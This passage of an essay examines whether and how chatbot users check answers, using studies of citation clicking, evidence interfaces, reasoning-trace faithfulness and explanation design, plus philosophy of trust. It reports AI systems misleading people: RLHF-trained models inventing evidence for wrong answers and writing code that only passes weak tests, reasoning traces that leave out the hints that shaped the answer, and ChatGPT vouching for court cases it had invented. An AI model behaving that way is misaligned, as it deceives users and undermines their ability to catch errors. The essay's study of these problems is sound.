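| 16 people thinking aloud while using ChatGPT | Clicking on a source | 64% |
| The trivia experiment | Clicking on a source | 26% |
| 12 students judging answers from nine chatbots | Clicking on a source, highest rate for any chatbot | about 12% |
| People rating answers to their own questions | Hovering over a citation | 10% |
| Ordinary Google searches | Clicking on a link in an AI summary | 1% |

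These studies used different questions and designs, so the table doesn't prove that being watched makes people check. But the people thinking aloud had an observer and a task, and most people who search Google have neither.

The third row comes from Ouyang and Narechania, who asked twelve students from one university to judge whether chatbots' answers were accurate. The task gave the students a direct reason to look at the sources, but they hovered over only about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%. The rates were lower for the other chatbots. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from chatbots with poor references. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

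The figures for Google searches come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which used browsing records that 900 American adults agreed to share for March 2025. People rarely clicked on the links in summaries. They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits) than when there was none (15%). Pew matched clicks to at most three of the links in each summary, so it may have missed a few clicks.

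Searches that produce AI summaries are often questions, which might lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. According to Xu and colleagues, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found that AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that users saw no measurable improvement in search quality or ease of finding information. The fall in clicks matters for checking because the ordinary results might have included a page that disagreed with the summary.

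Leaving a link closed is often sensible. Users don't need to open three pages to confirm a film's running time, and the tenant could read her lease instead of following the links. The 1% figure covers searches of all kinds, so we can't tell from it whether people click more when an error would be serious. It still shows that a company can't rely on users to find errors just because it supplies links. Users also have nothing to click when an answer mentions "research" without linking to any, which Biswas and Lin found was common.

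### Designs that make the check cheaper

Putting the evidence closer to the answer should make it easier to check. Ouyang and Narechania found that all nine chatbots placed references within the text, seven let users hover for a preview, and five used drop-down menus for further details. Students hovered more often than they clicked. This suggests that people will take a quick look when it requires almost no effort, although the study did not compare designs directly.

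Each design makes some of the five steps cheaper and leaves others to the user:

| Design | What it makes cheaper | What the user can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preview or drop-down extract | Seeing what the source is, and perhaps the relevant sentence | The rest of the page |
| Quoted passage beside the claim | Seeing whether the source supports the claim | The page's date and any exceptions |
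| Evidence for each separate claim | Finding claims without support and facts that the answer omits | Mistakes by the software that matches claims to evidence |
| Evidence shown before the answer | Judging the evidence before the answer can influence her | Facts that the search never found |

A quoted passage would let the tenant finish the third step in seconds. But it could also make her more likely to stop there, because the sentence about one month's notice would be right beside the answer and match it exactly. A better design would also show any nearby sentence that contains an exception and the date the department last updated the page.

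Lee and colleagues show the evidence first because people in their early tests tended to settle on the chatbot's answer before looking at anything else. The researchers watched how people used this design but did not measure whether it helped users catch more errors.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, did measure the effects of their design. PaperTrail breaks an AI answer into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in research papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows which of the papers' claims the answer leaves out, so it helps with the fifth step as well as the third.

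Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA tested PaperTrail. Each improved two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that showed the exact source passage when someone clicked on a highlight. The experiment compared two ways of making checks easier, so it can't show how either would compare with ordinary links.

| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
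|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their edits and final text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail made people trust the AI less, but they kept about as much of its writing. Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant.

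Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three reasons. Learning a new interface in a 20-minute task may have used up effort people would otherwise have spent on editing. People may have trusted the AI less but found the system as a whole more trustworthy because it showed its evidence. Or PaperTrail may have raised trust for some people and lowered it for others, so that the changes cancelled out in the average.

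The similarity score is also a flawed measure of reliance because it counts changed words rather than corrected mistakes. If a draft gives the wrong number of crew members for a Mars base, a researcher can fix it by changing one word, and the score barely moves. Someone who checks a claim and finds it right changes nothing. So the participants may have checked more with PaperTrail without editing more. They clicked on evidence about 12 times on average with PaperTrail, compared with 8 for the simpler interface, but this difference could be due to chance.

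The result still fits poorly with the view that people will check more if checking takes less effort. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people caught more errors when the explanation was easier to follow. The NASA researchers had detailed evidence next to each answer but did not edit more. The counterexample is imperfect because they rated PaperTrail as harder to use, so its checks may not have taken them any less effort. They were also unpaid volunteers working on a text that nobody would publish, so they had little to lose by leaving a mistake in.

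Another possible explanation is that errors take work to fix even after someone finds them. The decision rule leaves this work out, because it assumes that someone who catches an error can find the right answer with no further effort. A researcher who learns that a sentence has no support still has to read the papers, work out what the sentence should have said and rewrite it. PaperTrail made it easier to find a problem but did much less to help people fix it. If fixing errors is most of the work, making them easier to find will make people more suspicious without changing much of what they do.

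The tenant's repair is much easier. Once she has found the newer page, she only has to change the date in her letter.

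## Checking an answer through its displayed reasoning

Besides links, a chatbot may show the tenant some reasoning. It might run like this: she pays her rent monthly, her fixed term has ended, and tenants who pay monthly must give one month's notice, so she must give one month. Reading this may tell her what to check, but it doesn't verify the answer.

### Traces, summaries and explanations

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces before its answer. The trace can change the answer because a model builds each piece of text on what it has already written. A summary is a shorter account of the trace, like the one in Claude's chat window. An explanation justifies the answer to the user and is often written afterward. If the tenant asks "Why one month?" after getting her answer, the model's reply cannot have influenced that answer.

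Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the reasoning, while DeepSeek's R1 gives access to the full trace. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, mention displays that show only a status label, such as "planning" or "evaluating".

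Suppose the full trace contains the line "assuming her lease doesn't set a longer period", but the tenant sees only a two-sentence summary. The summary could easily leave out that line, which is the most useful one in the trace because it points her to the lease.

### Whether the reasoning is faithful

A trace or explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the model's answer to B, a faithful trace should mention it.

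*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 12 models. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The older DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, so newer models may be more faithful, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

The figures also depend on the method used to classify a response as acknowledging a hint. These results used a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A second automated procedure raised the top score to 97.6% but lowered the score of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, from 81.0% to 71.9%. Because the test needs the full trace, outsiders can't easily run it on a chatbot that shows only summaries.

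*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes another way to measure faithfulness, which is to change whatever the trace presented as decisive. If the tenant's trace states that she must give one month's notice because she pays monthly, and that weekly tenants need to give only a week, she could ask again and say that she pays weekly. If the answer is still one month, the trace probably misdescribed what the answer depended on. No single test can establish whether a trace is faithful, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that attempts to validate these measures remain tied to particular tasks.

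A trace can mention a hint without having affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace mattered. They cut the trace off after every step, let the model finish it 50 times, and recorded the share of completions that reached the same final answer. They counted a step as consequential if that share jumped by more than about 10 percentage points at that step and stayed there.

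In one experiment, researchers gave a small model 100 everyday moral disputes. Its responses contained at least one consequential step 58% of the time without a hint, but only 15% of the time with one. In most of the other 85% of hinted responses, the model was already heading for its answer, and nothing in the displayed reasoning changed that, including any line that mentioned the hint.

Consequential steps are also hard to recognise. In a geometry problem, the model twice suspected a mistake, in almost the same words. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change, but the second time it found a sign error and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues trained other models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The few steps these models rated highest were consequential more than half the time in responses that ended in a wrong answer, but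 at most 16% of the time in responses that ended in a right one. On a separate set of problems, the figure for responses with right answers was up to 29%.

These were small models doing mostly mathematics, so the percentages may not apply to the tenant's chatbot. But if a trained model can't find the steps that mattered, she is unlikely to find them by reading.

### Reasoning that a reader can test

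A user may not need to know whether the displayed reasoning is how the model reached its answer. Suppose she asks a chatbot how much of her $1,500 monthly rent she owes for 17 days of a 30-day month. The chatbot replies $850, explaining that $1,500 ÷ 30 = $50 a day and 17 × $50 = $850. The model may have arrived at $850 another way, in which case the explanation is unfaithful. She can still check both calculations herself, and if they are correct, she owes $850.

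A faithful account of the reasoning can still be useless to a user trying to check an answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a simple model that explains a decision by listing all the numerical weights behind it. The list is complete, but nobody could use it to tell whether the decision was right.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare this with problems that are slow to solve but quick to check, such as the mazes where Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted the AI's route.

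To support this, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and people working with the AI did better than either alone in only three. In those three, they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were public, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is a matter of degree. The split might look less clean if someone had sorted the tasks without knowing the results.

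They also point out that a check may work in only one direction. A valid route through a maze proves that there is a way out, but a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a mistake in the chatbot's reasoning doesn't prove that its answer is wrong. It could have cited a rule from another country and still given the right notice period for hers.

Or suppose the maze has three exits and you need to find the nearest. A route to one exit doesn't show which is nearest, and Fok and Weld expect people would need to see the shortest route to each. The tenant's explanation has the same gap. It names one rule that gives one month but doesn't show that no other rule applies to her.

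### An early test with true and false claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were false, and their writers had designed them to fool readers. Some people saw only the claim. Others also saw passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it.

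With no help, people judged 59% of claims correctly. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, and explanations were much faster, at about one minute a claim instead of two and a half. But the averages hide a large difference between the claims ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong:

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
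| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Those who caught the error had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself, as people also did in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues.

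Showing arguments for both sides fixed much of this, but people could no longer just adopt ChatGPT's verdict, and ChatGPT could make up a fact to argue convincingly for a false claim. If we take the percentages at face value, the two-sided version leads to more correct judgments only when the AI is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right about 78% of these claims. The break-even point is rough because each group had only 16 people and the model is long out of date. Still, a more accurate chatbot would make the two-sided version look worse on this measure.

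That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but accepting a wrong answer may cost far more than rejecting a right one.

### Traces and two-sided explanations on hard exam questions

Si and colleagues did not test reasoning traces, which were not yet common. Palod and colleagues did, in May 2026. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves, so they gave high-school graduates questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five conditions with 25 people in each:

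| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

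People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, and still accepted more right ones than people who saw the answer alone.

The paper's abstract overstates the results in this table. According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell the difference. One-sided explanations did raise acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. But traces did not, and they produced exactly as many correct judgments as two-sided explanations. Even summaries helped people slightly, both in accepting correct answers and in rejecting wrong ones. "False trust", the paper's name for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation, so every kind of explanation helped somewhat. Palod and colleagues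 reasonably attribute the high rate to people being unable to judge a bare answer on a subject they knew little about.

Most of these differences could also be due to chance. Each condition produced about 200 judgments. Even if those were all independent, the share of correct judgments would have to differ by about 10 percentage points between two conditions to make chance an unlikely explanation, and the largest difference is under 7. By the same rough standard, the only result unlikely to be due to chance is that people accepted more of the right answers when they saw a trace or a one-sided explanation.

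The people in the study were poor judges of which explanations helped them. When asked whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they rated one-sided explanations highest, with 83% of ratings favourable, although a different model had written these after the AI had answered. They rated full traces lowest, at 56.5%. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. A tenant who feels she understands after reading the reasoning should probably not take that feeling as evidence that the answer is right.

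### Measuring whether reasoning exposes errors

Counting correct judgments can make an explanation seem more useful than it is. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but catches no errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score that avoids this. A reader first judges each answer without its justification. The answers are then sorted into four groups by whether they are right and whether they were judged correctly. A reader then judges them with the justification. The score is the average of the share of correct judgments in each group at this second stage, so each group counts equally, however small.

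Here is an invented example with 100 answers about housing:

| The answer is | Judged without the justification | Number of answers | Judged correctly with it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correctly | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Right | Incorrectly | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Wrong | Correctly | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Wrong | Incorrectly | 5 | 1 | 20% |

With the justifications, the reader judges 89 of the 100 answers correctly, which sounds good. The balanced score is

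(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0.66.

A reader who accepted all 100 would get 90 right and score only 0.5, the same as guessing.

Zhu and colleagues calculated this score for seven models on five sets of questions, using three other language models in place of human raters. The more accurate models tended to score lower, and they lost most of their points on wrong answers. On school arithmetic problems, for example, OLMo2-7B got 75% of answers right and scored 0.76, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 got 96% right and scored 0.57. When the raters at first missed a wrong answer, the justification helped them catch it 47% of the time for OLMo2-7B and 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

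One exception was Llama4-Maverick, which was right on 90% of a set of competition problems and had the highest score of any model on that set. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to strong models, because they make fewer mistakes and the ones they still make are probably harder to spot. A weak model may make an obvious arithmetic slip, while a strong model may misread an ambiguous question. So the low scores don't show that a given error would be harder to spot in a strong model's reasoning than in a weak one's. They are still bad news for users, who have to catch the errors each model actually makes.

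The researchers also tested people. Nineteen students each judged sixteen answers to competition mathematics problems, eight with justifications and eight without. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is four judgments out of 152 of each kind, too few to show that justifications do harm. But the justifications didn't make the students more accurate either, perhaps because the students could work out the problems themselves. The language models that stood in for readers, when they had no room to reason, were right 55% of the time without justifications and about 85% with them.

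Simply rewriting a justification didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, more formal language and shorter text, and each lowered the score on the arithmetic problems. Two other methods worked better.

For mathematics, the researchers had a model compare the answer with several alternative answers to the same question, note where the reasoning differed, and rewrite the justification to flag the doubtful steps. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. It didn't work reliably for factual questions, where the alternative answers gave the model no dependable way to spot a false claim. For those, the researchers split the justification into separate claims, had a stronger model judge each one, and inserted a visible note beside any claim it judged false or couldn't verify. This raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

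Both methods add information that was not in the original justification. The tenant can copy the first by asking the same question in a few new chats and looking for the step where the reasoning diverges. If one chat assumes that her fixed term has ended and another doesn't, she can look up whether it has. She has less reason to copy the second, because if she had access to a stronger model, she could ask it about her notice period directly.

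### Training that rewards convincing answers

Wrong answers may be convincing partly because of how developers train models. When Zhu and colleagues followed one small model through its training, its accuracy on arithmetic rose from 66% to 82% after a stage that taught it to produce responses people prefer. But when raters had first missed a wrong answer, they caught it after seeing the model's justification only 60% of the time, down from 72% before that stage.

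Wen, Zhong and colleagues had already found a larger effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that uses people's ratings, usually through a second model that predicts them. The researchers used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

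Training the models made people approve more of the output but hardly made it more accurate. On the reading questions, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. For programs, the share rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and made arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones still passed the simple tests that people tended to write.

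Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. A convincing wrong answer got the same approval as a right one, so training encouraged both. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the judges were easier to fool because they had little time. Developers now also train models on problems where software can check the final answer, as Du and colleagues describe. This rewards correct answers more reliably than the approval training did. But if training rewards only the final answer, it does nothing to make the reasoning easier for a person to check.

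### Whether displayed reasoning encourages deference

Lack and colleagues, writing in November 2026, think companies should be much more cautious about showing reasoning to users. They argue, from earlier studies and without new data, that a phrase such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence" makes a chatbot seem able to exercise judgment because it resembles a person thinking. People who also believe that computers are more objective or more intelligent than they are will then think its judgment worth deferring to. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some clinicians who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts commented that "the model must know something I don't".

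They also argue that better faithfulness would not solve the problem, because a chatbot could report exactly how it reached a wrong answer and the user might still accept it. This seems right, and it is a reason not to treat the scores in *Lie to Me* as a measure of how safe it is to rely on a trace.

Lack and colleagues' recommendation to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all is harder to accept. It would protect someone who reads a fluent argument and stops there, but it would also take away the two lines of arithmetic that let the tenant confirm her $850. The data from Palod and colleagues also don't show that traces lead people to accept more wrong answers. Lack and colleagues base their claim about the power of empty explanations partly on the experiment by Ding and colleagues, which tested random citations, not reasoning, and found no clear rise in trust from them.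 Their argument is stronger for medicine, their main example, where a patient often has no step she could test.

### Finding the step that carries the answer

Reasoning is easier to check when it is short and plain. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people examples of reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the sound examples. With the most popular format, which began with an explicit plan, those rates were 57.1% and 19.2%. Each person judged each format only once, so a handful of people could account for the difference in false alarms.

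*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) introduces a display that splits reasoning into self-contained steps and shows which earlier steps each one relies on. People found it more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. Given what Lim and colleagues found about popular formats, we can't tell from this whether people would catch more errors with it.

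The examples in Lim and colleagues' study had about four steps on average. The traces that Du and colleagues studied often had hundreds, and nobody will test them all. Even with the short examples, people agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer. It helps to ask of each step whether the answer would change if that step were false.

The tenant doesn't need to know which step moved the model for this. As Du and colleagues point out, an answer can depend logically on a step that had no measurable effect on the model, because the model would have got there anyway. She is looking for the steps that the conclusion needs, and she can find those by thinking about notice periods instead of about the model. She should also look for something the reasoning needs but never states. In her case there are four:

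| What the answer needs | If it is false | How she can test it |
|---|---|---|
| She pays rent monthly | A different rule may apply | She already knows |
| Her fixed term has ended | She may not be free to leave yet | The dates in her lease |
| Monthly tenants must give one month's notice | The legal period is different | A current government page |
| Her lease doesn't set a longer period (never stated) | She owes another month's rent | The notice clause in her lease |

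On the figures used earlier, three-quarters of the risk of error comes from her lease, so she should test the unstated assumption first. If the trace had included a line such as "Let me double-check. Yes, one month is correct", she could ignore that line, because it contains nothing she can look up and might have appeared even if the answer was wrong.

If she can't find the weak point herself, she can ask the chatbot for the best argument that she needs to give more than one month's notice. She shouldn't decide by which side sounds better, since a model can produce a convincing argument for a false claim. But the reply might mention that some leases require two months, which she can then check in her own lease.

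Sometimes the reasoning contains nothing she can test. The chatbot might write only that "monthly tenancies are generally flexible" and that one month "is considered reasonable". Then she should treat the answer as if it came with no reasoning and check the lease directly.

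## Commitments that discourage checking

In an example from Jeremy Wanderer and Leo Townsend, two parents go out for the evening and watch their babysitter on a video feed the whole time. Most people would say the parents don't trust her. Philosophers call this kind of watching or re-checking "monitoring", and many think it conflicts with trust. The example suggests that we may have a reason not to check on someone even when checking would be easy and useful. If that is also true of chatbots, the decision rule leaves out a reason not to check.

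### Why monitoring seems to show distrust

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes several accounts of how trust differs from mere reliance. In Katherine Hawley's account, you trust someone when you think she has committed herself to something and you rely on her to follow through. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat what is left. You rely on the leftovers, but you can't complain if one day there are none. You could complain if the two of you regularly ate together and she had told you what she would bring the next day, but then didn't bring it.

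On this account, the babysitter has clearly committed herself to looking after the child, but whether the parents trust her depends on why they are watching. If they are watching so that they can rush home at the first mistake, they are not really relying on her. They may trust her completely if they are watching because they miss the baby.

*Demoralising Trust* defends a similar view, that when we trust someone we expect them to act because of some commitment, which need not be moral. We can trust colleagues to do a good job without judging their characters. On either version, it is hard to see what commitment a chatbot could have. Karen Jones counts firms among the things people can trust, so perhaps the tenant could trust the company behind the chatbot. But OpenAI and Google tell her in their disclaimers not to count on that, and neither company has committed to getting her notice period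 right.

C. Thi Nguyen thinks of trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't keep wondering whether it will hold. On this view, parents who keep questioning what the babysitter is doing don't trust her, whatever she has promised. The view also allows people to trust a chatbot, which Hawley's account makes difficult. But a sensible climber stops questioning her rope only after she has inspected it, and the tenant has made no such check of her chatbot.

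Arnon Keren argues that reasons to trust someone are also reasons against taking precautions. Parents who merely think a babysitter is very likely to do well might still find a cheap camera worth having, but parents who trust her have a reason to leave it off.

Not every precaution shows distrust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend a teenager the car for a summer job and buy extra insurance. They still trust the teenager, but they wouldn't if they followed the car to work. Monitoring can even help to restore trust. After an affair, couples therapists often encourage the unfaithful partner to give the other access to their phone or explain where they have been, because promises no longer count for much. The therapists expect the monitoring to taper off as evidence of trustworthiness builds up. And when a check applies to everyone, as at airport security, few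 people take it as an accusation. The camera probably hurts the babysitter because it expresses doubt about her.

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, distinguishes trusting someone from acting as if you trust them. Suppose a friend has agreed to meet you for dinner, and you learn that all her other friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening. You doubt that she will come, but you go to the restaurant anyway. If you tell her this when she arrives, she may be more bothered that you doubted her than impressed that you came anyway. Hieronymi concludes that full trust includes believing that the person will do what you trust her to do. The usefulness of trust, or a wish to spare someone's feelings, can be a reason to act as if you trust them, but it doesn't support that belief.

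Distinguishing reasons to act from reasons to believe is useful with chatbots because much of what discourages people from checking an answer has nothing to do with whether it is right. A tenant facing a deadline may have good reason to post her letter now, but the deadline isn't evidence that the notice period is one month.

### Giving someone your word

Some philosophers think that telling a person something gives her more than evidence. If the tenant overhears her neighbour muttering "one month" over his own lease, she learns what he thinks. If he turns to her and tells her that it is one month, he also gives her an assurance, which means he takes responsibility for its being true. Richard Moran argues that this gives her a different kind of reason to believe him, one she has only because he offered it to her.

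Hinchman's *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* describes an assurance as an invitation to trust. If you trust a friend to plan a picnic, you don't need to do anything to express that trust. You can think about something else, assured that she will do it. This is what you gain by trusting her, and in return you risk betrayal.

For Hinchman, the hearer doesn't need positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, but she must be sensitive to evidence that he isn't, and stop relying on him if it appears. The invitation also gives her a reason only if he is reliable about the matter. If the neighbour sincerely tells the tenant "one month" but knows nothing about leases, his word gives her no reason, even if she thinks it does.

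This helps explain why the neighbour might mind if she thanked him and then rang the landlord to ask whether he was right. She would seem to have accepted his invitation and then turned it down.

### Whether a check can wrong a chatbot

The tenant doesn't hurt a chatbot by checking its answer against her lease, and she can't damage a friendship with it by asking for proof. So even if respect sometimes gives her a reason not to check what a person tells her, that reason doesn't seem to apply to a chatbot.

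This difference can change whether she should check an answer. Suppose a check would prevent an average loss of $15 and take $4 worth of her time, but would also hurt her neighbour's feelings, which she would pay $20 to avoid. She should take the neighbour's word, but she should check the answer of an equally reliable chatbot, because that wouldn't hurt anyone's feelings. For her notice period, the check prevents an average loss of $114, so she should read the lease whether the neighbour or the chatbot gave the answer, though she needn't tell the neighbour.

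People trust partly out of respect, but also because they can't question everything. A climber who keeps inspecting her rope will never finish the climb, though the rope has no feelings. The same is true of chatbots, but the decision rule already includes the effort of checking, so that effort isn't an additional reason to trust, as respect would have been. Once the tenant has counted the ten minutes it takes to read her lease, she can't count them again as a reason to trust the chatbot.

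The rule leaves out the effort of deciding whether to check. If a user estimated probabilities before believing an answer about a film's running time, she would waste more than she could save. She may do better with a settled policy of accepting some kinds of answer, if such a policy can be rational.

### Faith as acting without more evidence

In *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, Buchak (2017) defends a similar kind of commitment. On her account, having faith in a claim means being willing to take a risk on it without first looking for more evidence. This covers religious faith and ordinary cases, such as confiding in a friend without asking others whether she gossips. The person must care whether the claim is true, and her evidence must leave some room for doubt. She can still look at more evidence, as a theologian with faith does when she keeps studying, as long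 as her commitment doesn't depend on what she finds.

Buchak adds in *Rational Faith and Justified Belief* that faith need not be blind, because people can base it on evidence they already have. Faith also comes in degrees. Someone may have enough faith that God exists to attend a service, but not enough to give away all her money. A chatbot user might have enough faith in an answer to plan her evening around it, but not enough to give notice on her flat.

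The mathematician I. J. Good proved that, under the standard theory of rational choice, free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. Buchak replies in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* that evidence is often not free, and that faith can be rational under the standard theory when gathering evidence or postponing a decision has drawbacks. She also thinks that a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes, and that such a person can sometimes be right to refuse free evidence.

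Her example is Mary, who is choosing a business partner. Andy would be worth 9 points to her if he is honest and −1 if he has committed fraud. Bob is a safe choice, worth 7. Mary is 90% sure that Andy is innocent, but an investigation will soon report. She expects these results:

| | Andy is innocent | Andy is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Report clears him | 80% | 8% |
| Report blames him | 10% | 2% |

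A report that blames Andy would be wrong five times out of six, so it would lower Mary's confidence in him only from 90% to 83%. But that drop would be enough to make her choose Bob, because she is cautious.

To score each option, Buchak starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Squaring makes these chances smaller, so the improvements count for less. The scores are

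choosing Andy now: −1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.10

waiting for the report: −1 + 0.92² × 8 + 0.8² × 2 = 7.05.

Both beat Bob's 7, and Mary does best by choosing Andy without waiting, although waiting is free.

We can see why without the squares. If Mary follows the report, she avoids losing 8 points in the 2% of cases where it correctly blames Andy, and she loses 2 points in the 10% where it wrongly blames him. On average, following it prevents a loss of 0.16 points and causes a loss of 0.20. Someone who cared only about averages would choose Andy even after a bad report, so the report would be useless to that person but harmless. But a bad report would change Mary's mind, so her faith protects her from a weak check.

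Buchak gives three conditions under which faith like Mary's is rational:

- She is already fairly confident.
- Evidence against the claim would not be conclusive.
- Postponing the decision is costly, or she is especially keen to avoid bad outcomes.

The tenant's lease fails the second condition. Suppose she is 92% confident in the chatbot's answer of "one month", and that reading the lease would expose 95% of wrong answers and make her doubt 2% of right ones. Her confidence would fall to about 20% if the lease seemed to disagree with the chatbot, so she should read it.

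Buchak's argument applies better to weak checks. The tenant could ask a friend who once rented in another city and is often wrong about such things. If hearing him say "I think it's two" would be enough to make her give two months' notice, she may be better off not asking.

Buchak also values faith because it lets people carry out long, risky projects without reconsidering them at every setback. Few chatbot answers require that kind of commitment. Someone following a chatbot's year-long plan for learning Spanish might make little progress if she reconsidered the plan every week, but she loses almost nothing by looking up a word to check the chatbot's translation.

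### Reasons and pulls

A reason not to check makes skipping the check a better choice. The answer may be more likely to be right, the check may cost more or achieve less, or checking may wrong someone. A pull only makes the user less likely to check. The same commitment can be either:

| What discourages checking | It gives a reason if | It is only a pull if |
|---|---|---|
| Her own policy of not checking | She adopted it for questions like this one | She has carried it over from films to leases |
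| The reply "I have verified this" | These words mostly accompany right answers | They are about as common with wrong answers |
| A deadline | Waiting would cost more than the check would save | She has time but feels hurried |
| A workplace rule | Someone else checks the answers | It only sets a number of replies per hour |
| A trusted brand | The company has tested answers like this one | She knows the name from its other products |

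The chatbot's assurance is the easiest of these to misjudge. Suppose 8% of answers are wrong, and "I have verified this" appears with 90% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones. An answer with these words still has about a 7.6% chance of being wrong. If the words appeared with only 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, perhaps because the software added them only after finding a supporting page, the chance would fall to about 1.9%, and the tenant would have reason to worry less. Even then, reading the lease would prevent an average loss of about $27 and take $4 worth of the tenant's time.

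A user can't tell from the wording of an AI's assurance whether it is well founded. ChatGPT, for example, assured a user that court cases it had invented were real. Users can instead ask for the page and sentence that support an answer, and check them.

A deadline can be a very good reason to act before checking. Suppose her notice has to arrive today to count from this month, and the only copy of her lease is in the letting agent's office, which has closed. If she waits, she will certainly owe another $1,500, and the check would prevent an average loss of only $114. She should deliver the letter today but still check the lease tomorrow, because she might find out about a mistake in time to postpone her move.

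Workplace rules are more awkward because the worker may have a reason to skip checks that the customer doesn't share. If a letting agent has to answer 30 tenants an hour, each check leaves him less time for the others, so he has a reason to skip some. The tenant who reads his reply gains nothing from his quota, probably doesn't know about it, and may assume that he looked up her lease.

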